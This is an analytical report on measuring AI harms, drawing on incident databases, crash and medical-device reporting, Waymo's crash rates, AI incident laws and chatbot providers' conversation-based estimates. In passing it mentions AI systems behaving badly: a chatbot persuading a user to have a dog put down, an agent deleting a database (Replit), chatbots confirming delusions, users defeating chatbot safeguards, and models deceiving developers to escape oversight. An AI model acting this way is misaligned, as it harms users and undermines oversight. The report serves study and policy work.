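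News selection could also explain part of it. A deepfake of a politician is more newsworthy than a user who loses a little money by following a chatbot's bad advice. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be overreported and that people often conceal their use of AI at work or in their studies. When an article didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake. The 60% is therefore a share of published allegations and a poor basis for allocating a safety budget.

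Hoffmann's report on mechanisms of harm covers all kinds of AI and asks what turned a system's deployment into damage. It distinguishes six pathways, three of them intentional:

| Mechanism | Example from the database |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build apps that turn photographs into fake nudes |
| Misuse | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Users write prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
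| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates home-care hours for over 19% of the people in a programme |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers uphold more than half of a voice system's accusations of cheating, though it flagged 97% of tests |
| Integration harm | Starbucks's scheduling software does its job but leaves workers with unpredictable hours |

In a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failure contributed to 89, or 45%. In another 48, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model is involved. The distinction matters for prevention because a developer's safeguards can hinder misuse of its own model but do nothing about an app whose maker intends harm. Most incidents in the sample were unintentional, but Hoffmann raised that share by treating borderline cases as unintentional.

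The two analyses are reasonably consistent. Malicious use is prominent in Li and colleagues' cases because many of them involve deepfakes, while Hoffmann's sample also includes driver assistance, face recognition and benefits algorithms. The examples are probably more useful than the percentages. The cheating case shows how human review can fail. Two members of staff had to agree before a test became invalid, yet the British government still cancelled thousands of visas based on a system that flagged nearly everyone as suspect.

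### A test against California's collision reports

An analyst using a database that tracked reality would reach roughly the same conclusions as one with complete records. Abraham and colleagues tested this with the driverless-car collisions that companies must report to California. Governments often act on the phase of an epidemic without knowing the number of cases, so the researchers defined phases for AI incidents instead of requiring the counts to match. There are six: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic (persisting at a steady level) and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

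The researchers used the same rule to assign each month from January 2019 to February 2025 two phases, one for the database's incidents and one for California's collisions. Each phase depended on how high the count was for that series and whether it was rising or falling. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months.

Some matches would occur by luck. If the database puts 20% of its months in a phase and California's reports put 30% there, the two will coincide on that phase in about 6% of months even if they are unrelated. Adding up these products for all the phases gave an expected agreement of 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

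*kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An analyst who inferred the phase of driverless-car risk from the database would have done little better than guessing. By comparison, kappa was 0.79 when a second person independently matched database incidents to companies for Chincholikar and Chawla.

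Much of the disagreement comes from months in which the database has no incidents, which make up 46 of the 85 months the paper counts (its stated dates span only 74). The rule classifies these months as "no evidenced occurrence", but California recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could never match. The phases agreed in only 13 of the other 39 months. A separate method for detecting abrupt changes found five in California's reports and three in the database, two of which coincided with California's.

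Abraham and colleagues report in their abstract that expert readers of the same database found boundaries between periods that the statistics had missed. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the experts were the researchers themselves, who had also analysed California's reports, and they calculated no kappa for their reading. They excluded Tesla's cars and incidents outside California, then used the articles to identify which companies were operating. The three turning points they found were Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led to Cruise's exit.

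They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents would mostly reflect miles driven. The reading could therefore identify when more cars were on the road but not whether each car had become more dangerous, as the paper acknowledges. The reading does show that the articles contain useful information that a monthly count omits. No one has tested whether independent experts could recover that information without seeing the official reports.

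### Incidents in companies' securities filings

Companies know about failures that never reach the press, and American listed companies must tell investors about important events. Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many of the database's incidents appear in these disclosures. Of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could link 307 to a US-listed domestic company. These incidents involved 21 companies, and more than half were at Alphabet and Meta. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports over the following 12 months.

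Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the filings reported a related legal consequence without properly describing the incident. For 278, the company had published only a general warning about similar technology or harm, and 84 of these warnings matched the incident on both. For the remaining 22, the filings contained no related language. The search seems to have been thorough, since the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

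Companies mostly disclosed incidents that involved financial effects or formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise. The low disclosure rate is not evidence that companies broke the law, because the duty to disclose depends on whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important, and few chatbot errors matter much to Alphabet's shareholders. The study also cannot show how many failures companies kept from the public, because it covered only incidents already in the database. It does show that securities filings are far too sparse to serve as a second record of AI harms.

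### Estimating how many cases are missing

With a good second record, researchers could use the overlap between the two to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 are on both. List A then contains 60 of list B's 300, or 20%. If list A also contains 20% of all incidents, the total must be five times its length:

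*estimated total = 200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000*

The lists together contain 440 different incidents (200 + 300 − 60), which leaves an estimated 560 that are on neither.

The calculation requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an incident on list B is no more likely than any other to be on list A. Lists that draw on the same news violate this. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred, the press covered only 500, and both lists are random selections from those 500. They would share about 120 incidents, and the formula would give 200 × 300 / 120 = 500. This is the number of incidents the press covered, and it would be the same however many the press missed.

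Real databases probably overlap even more, because striking stories are more likely to appear in both. With 150 shared incidents, the estimate would drop to 400, below even the number the press covered. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both include the Replit deletion because Lemkin publicised it, but neither would include a data loss that a firm kept quiet about.

The databases can also influence the news they draw on. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran a headline about a "study" finding such fraud on an industrial scale. A program that searches the news could easily wrongly count that article as new evidence.

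Missed matches have the opposite effect. The two Replit entries have different titles and dates one day apart, so software might not recognise them as the same event. If an analyst missed half of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 2,000. The estimate from these two databases could therefore be too low or too high, and the analyst couldn't tell which from the result alone. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as compulsory reports, insurance claims or hospital records, and would cover the same kind of harm in the same place and period.

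### What a database count can support

Without such a list, a news-based count is at best a lower bound on the number of harms, and only after someone has removed the hazards, merged the duplicates and checked the allegations. The OECD's count of 17,629 is not a minimum number of harms.

Hoffmann found at least eleven incidents in the AI Incident Database in which faulty face recognition led to a wrongful arrest. If the reports are accurate, they show that a false match can put an innocent person in custody despite whatever checks the police had, and the individual cases can show which checks failed. But they don't show how often this happens, and the people in them may differ from those whose arrests no journalist heard about.

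## Compulsory reports on vehicles, medical devices and advanced AI

When the law requires companies to report accidents, an incident can be recorded even if no journalist covers it. But reports give only the number of incidents, and calculating a rate also requires data on how much the systems are used. Driverless cars are the best-measured AI systems because American companies must report their crashes and the largest operator also publishes its mileage. Reports are also compulsory for medical devices, but there is no record of how much the devices are used. The reporting requirements for advanced AI models are new and narrow.

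### The American crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order binds only the 106 manufacturers and operators it currently names. It covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive.

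NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so handing control back to the driver at the last moment doesn't remove the duty. The deadline depends on the consequences:

| Consequence of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
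|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Following month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Following month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

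The duty begins when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a customer's complaint or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company that fails to report risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The $1,000 threshold is new. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) gives an example of what used to count as a crash, a car scraping its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies. A chart of reports spanning June 2025 could therefore show a fall even if the cars crashed as often as before.

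Level 2 reports are much less complete. Private owners drive most of these cars, and a manufacturer without a data link may never hear of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. The share of crashes reported differs between manufacturers, so ranking them by number of reports could penalise the one that monitors its cars best.

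The order doesn't require companies to report the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. NHTSA declined to add mileage in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a program for comparing technologies, and says it can request mileage during an investigation. It expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give researchers another chance to ask for the vehicle counts or mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

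### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
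|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then weight each small area by its share of Waymo's miles, because dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

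Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also have to use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi company's record includes only its own car. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are, so the benchmark counts crashed vehicles.

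NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate for human drivers by 0.68, raising it from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbags, so any underreporting of those crashes by human drivers makes its cars look worse by comparison.

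The percentages imply about 183 Waymo crashes with injuries where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and three with serious injuries where it predicts 58. Three is so few that chance could easily have made it one or six. Statisticians usually model such counts with the *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each number of independent events when the average is known. A count of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the benchmark is right, the reduction in serious-injury crashes is therefore between 85% and 99%. The same calculation gives 79% to 85% for all injury crashes.

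These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark or missing records. Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks the case "unknown" until it obtains one. A few late reports could double the count of three serious crashes, but the conclusion would hardly change, since even ten would be 83% below the benchmark.

Intersections account for 46% of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes there, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Its advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where it had 88 compared with a predicted 169. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

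### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's researchers developed this method, and the company profits from the result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the best independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurance institute. They corrected for reporting differences by removing the driverless crashes that an ordinary person wouldn't have reported to police, rather than adding unreported human crashes. They read the company's description of each crash and judged that 22% of 736 met this standard.

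Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers given in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The results by city vary more. Police-reportable crashes were 76% less frequent than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% less frequent in Los Angeles, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco. In Austin they were 4% more frequent, though the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may explain part of the gap. I trust the finding of a large overall reduction more than either figure for a single city.

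Teoh and colleagues still depended on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions that the companies wrote. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tested such descriptions using 2,450 crashes reported by all operators. Jang used a language model to judge from the text which vehicle had struck the other. Of 26 crashes in which the contact areas recorded on the form showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model recognised only seven. At least 7.5% of the narratives for injury crashes didn't mention an injury that the form recorded elsewhere. The form's structured fields are therefore better evidence than the narratives, though the company fills in both.

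Others object to the benchmark itself, because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That average is the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on current road safety, as the company argues. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, but no public source gives the crashes and mileage of such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. The age of the car seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the newest ones.

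Robotaxis are also sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people who could be injured in a crash. Jang found no passenger aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes compared for severity, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones, 44% of the driverless ones with a passenger, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driver crashes in the share that injured someone.

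That figure concerns what happens once a crash has occurred, so subtracting 42% from Waymo's reduction in crashes per mile would be a mistake. Waymo replies, persuasively, that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. Another test is to count only miles with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the benchmark.

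The objection about easier conditions mostly limits where the results apply. Comparing drivers in the same districts removes much of the difference in difficulty, but some remains because the mileage data can't be adjusted for time of day. None of Waymo's five areas has much snow, so a low crash rate on the streets of Phoenix is weak evidence about a Minnesota freeway in January. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* also reports that the company suspended service in San Antonio after floodwater swept away one of its cars.

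### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

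*e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it applies to any test in which nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues saw no deletions in 15 sessions with a separate database, which on its own rules out only failure rates above about 20% (18% by the exact formula).

A common reference figure for American roads is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet is no worse than this takes about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a single death. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when no company had driven close to that distance.

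Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close. But the rule requires zero deaths, and Waymo's page includes deaths in the category of serious injuries without giving their number. Each death raises the distance required:

| Deaths observed | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
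| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 965 million |

A fleet that is truly twice as safe as average would still have about five deaths in a billion miles, and would need to drive roughly that far to show that it is no worse than average. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told The New Republic that Waymo must drive a billion miles before anyone knows how fatalities turn out.

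The 1.09 figure is also a rough benchmark for Waymo, because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. A proper test would need a benchmark for deaths built the same way as the one for injuries. Until there is one, serious injuries are the best available guide, since 58 expected events provide far more information than a handful. But they can't rule out a rare failure in driverless cars that is unusually lethal.

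### Operators without published mileage

Cruise, Zoox and other companies have reported crashes without publishing their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang got a partial answer from the crashes alone, using a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. Every rear-end collision has a vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so across all human drivers the ratio of the two is 1. If other drivers hit a fleet's cars roughly in proportion to how much those cars are on the road, the number of times the cars are struck can stand in for mileage.

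In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The insurance institute's mileage-based study implies a similar ratio for Waymo. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, for a ratio of 0.09 / 0.60, or 0.15. Jang's ratio is 0.14 when the dominant operator is excluded, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence on the smaller fleets is thin.

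The ratio would be misleadingly good if driverless cars provoked collisions by braking abruptly. Jang looked for one sign of this, an unusual tendency to be stationary when hit, and didn't find it in rear-end crashes. A fleet with an excellent ratio could still have a very high overall crash rate.

Comparing companies using the federal files poses other problems. Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tow counts are also misleading because they partly reflect how companies recover their vehicles. Fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, so only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 for the other vehicle.

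### Medical devices

American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which includes reports on AI products such as software that analyzes scans.

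*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and another 66% were hazards that could have led to harm. Problems with the data entering the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% came from the way people used the device rather than from the device itself, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. Because that 7% is fewer than 20 events, the estimate of the danger is imprecise, but it is a reason to investigate how clinicians use these products.

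Clinicians would not recognise many failures of medical AI as malfunctions. Software that misses a tumour appears to work normally, unlike a pump that has stopped. The cancer may be found a year later, when nobody may think to check what the software recommended. A gradual loss of accuracy, as a hospital's patients or scanners change, is even harder to describe as an event. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the database's reports on AI devices and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

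Recalls provide a second record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. The 60 devices are 6% of the total, but this share is a poor measure of the risk to a patient because it counts a program that thousands of hospitals use every day the same as one that hardly anybody bought. A recall also shows only that someone recognised a defect, which may not have hurt anyone.

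Researchers can't calculate a rate from either record, because manufacturers don't have to publish how many patients or scans their software processes. The FDA warns against using its report counts to calculate how often events occur. Even with a full record of use, researchers would still have to choose whether to divide by outputs, decisions or patients, a choice Santoro describes for hospitals.

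In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on reporting systems of this kind to propose one for AI. They would start by requiring reports for a narrow set of severe events and leave other reports voluntary, because broad or vague requirements can overwhelm the system with poor data. The new AI laws mostly make reporting compulsory, and the American state laws are very narrow.

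### Reporting duties in the AI laws

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced, or *frontier*, models.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom, and how soon |
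|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, with some duties for organisations that use them | Serious incidents | National authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
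| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours |

The duties in Article 55 began in August 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act applies from 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

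The definitions exclude much of what people would call AI harm. The EU's "serious incident" includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's "critical safety incident" is far narrower. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also includes loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, if either causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight.

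Neither the Replit deletion nor, in most circumstances, one person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot would qualify under SB 53, though a death could qualify under the EU's definition if the provider's system led to it. So California could go a year without reports even if a great many injuries occurred. The lack of reports would be evidence only about the rare events the law describes, and only if developers had noticed them.

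Little of this information will reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of European report go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither American state law requires public disclosure of the incidents. SB 53 provides for an anonymised annual summary, but only from January 2027, so as of December 2026 none of these laws had required anyone to publish incident data. The laws also don't require companies to report the number of conversations or decisions alongside the incidents.

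Whether other countries require incident reports for AI depends on what counts as incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea as well as the EU and California. China's 2023 regulation requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, and this could include material that harms nobody. Mengesha and colleagues (May 2026) count only the EU, California and New York as having mandates specific to AI incidents.

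Wei and Heim also explain that a single system seldom serves both punishment and learning, because people are reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. In American aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a confidential system for voluntary reports. The order from NHTSA, the car regulator, instead requires companies to report to the agency that regulates them. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. Reluctance to report matters little for deaths and airbag deployments, which are hard to conceal. But a near miss inside an AI company may leave no trace outside the company's own logs, so a confidential channel might well produce more reports of near misses than a legal duty would.

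## Estimates from providers' conversation records

Chatbot companies log ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, so they can calculate the share of all use in which a problem appears, which can't be done from incident databases. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such estimates. The logs are private, so outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' counting, and the problems are rare enough that small errors in labelling can make the estimates badly wrong.

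### From conversations to a rate

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They worked in five steps:

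1. They drew a random sample of conversations.
2. A small language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, using written criteria.
3. They compared the models' labels with human labels on a test set.
4. They divided the number of conversations at each level by the size of the sample.
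5. To protect privacy, a model summarised the relevant conversations and software grouped similar summaries. The researchers read a description of each group, with illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations.

Errors can occur at several of these steps. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the rest never reached the larger model. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that standard is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The group descriptions also didn't always match the transcripts.

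Human labels are also imperfect. When clinicians judged chatbot replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI has also acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle and spread over several messages, which makes some cases hard for anyone to spot in a single message.

### Why most flags can be wrong

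Suppose that 0.1% of conversations really show a problem. A classifier catches 90% of them, which is its *sensitivity*, and correctly passes 99.5% of the others, which is its *specificity*. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce roughly these results:

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Passed | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |
| **Total** | **100** | **99,900** | **100,000** |

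The classifier flags 0.59% of conversations, almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of its flags are correct (90 of 590). Ordinary conversations outnumber those with the problem 999 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many more false flags than correct ones.

An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can undo this. If *p* is the true rate, the flagged rate consists of the cases caught plus the false alarms:

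*flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Here that is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895, or 0.1%.

A small error in the assumed specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the analyst assumed 99.5% but the true specificity were 99.4%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If the true specificity were 99.6%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 ordinary conversations with reliable human labels.

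Having people read only the flagged conversations takes less work. If they confirm 15.3% of the flagged conversations, which make up 0.59% of the total, the classifier has caught true cases in 0.09% of all conversations. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.1% again. This method doesn't require knowing the specificity, but someone has to read private and often harrowing material. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with it. Sensitivity also remains hard to measure, because finding the missed cases means searching a large number of conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

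### OpenAI's weekly estimates of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
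| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put the number who talk to it about suicide at 1.2 million. The same calculation gives 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for emotional attachment. Adding the three groups would count some people more than once, because one user can belong to several.

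All three figures describe users' states rather than harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have made it before opening the app, and the reply may have helped. Estimating harm requires knowing how the chatbot answered, which is why Mengesha and colleagues combined the 0.15% with failure rates from tests. Emotional attachment is the closest of the three to a harm that ChatGPT itself could cause. OpenAI's criteria cover attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, but conversation logs usually show affection more clearly than they show neglect of other people.

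The figures also cover a single week. Over a year, the number of people who talked about suicide could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people did so every week, to 62 million, if a different 1.2 million did so each week. A weekly share isn't enough to determine where in that range the number falls.

OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to catch more true cases. It doesn't publish the sensitivity or specificity behind these estimates, so outsiders can't correct them for misclassification. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary message in 10,000, false positives alone would account for the entire 0.01% estimate for psychosis and mania.

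Errors also add up when a company counts users. Suppose a classifier checks messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Among people who send 100 messages a week, about 0.1% would be wrongly flagged at least once that week, which is two thirds of the published figure for suicidal planning. OpenAI may well avoid this by checking flags a second time or reading whole conversations, but this can't be confirmed from the published percentages alone.

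OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly and that later ones might not be comparable. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Applying the earlier 0.15% estimate to them would give 1.8 million people a week, but this assumes that all 1.2 billion use ChatGPT every week and that the mix of users and their conversations have stayed the same since the estimate was made a year earlier.

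### The first report on teenage use

OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, mainly covers how long teenagers use ChatGPT and for what purpose. Reuters summarised the figures in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026). Fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Reuters's account does not include the share of teenagers who show signs of distress.

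Average use can be low even when a few people use ChatGPT heavily. Suppose that out of 1,000 teenagers, 985 spend 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 15 spend 200 minutes. The average is 14.8 minutes, but those 15 teenagers account for a fifth of the total time. If harm depends on long conversations, the average is close to useless, and the 2% is the more important figure. Among 10 million teenage users, 2% is 200,000 people.

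The result for break reminders lacks a comparison group. Many conversations would end within five minutes without a reminder, particularly after a long session. OpenAI could test the reminders by withholding them from a random share of conversations and comparing how soon conversations ended with and without them.

Providers also can't be certain which users are teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, applies to people who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. Figures based on that group would miss a 15-year-old who claims to be 25 and whom the system estimates to be an adult. Such teenagers may differ from the rest, for instance because they want to avoid parental controls.

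OpenAI's other usage figures cover broad categories. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. A teenager who looked up a single fact would presumably count, even if they spent the rest of the week confiding in ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on outside testing, rated the product an unacceptable risk, in part because parental alerts failed.

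### Potential and actual harm in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues went beyond counting distress, using criteria that also cover what the chatbot did. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured *potential*, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They then looked for signs that it had, which they call *actualized* disempowerment.

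| Type | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
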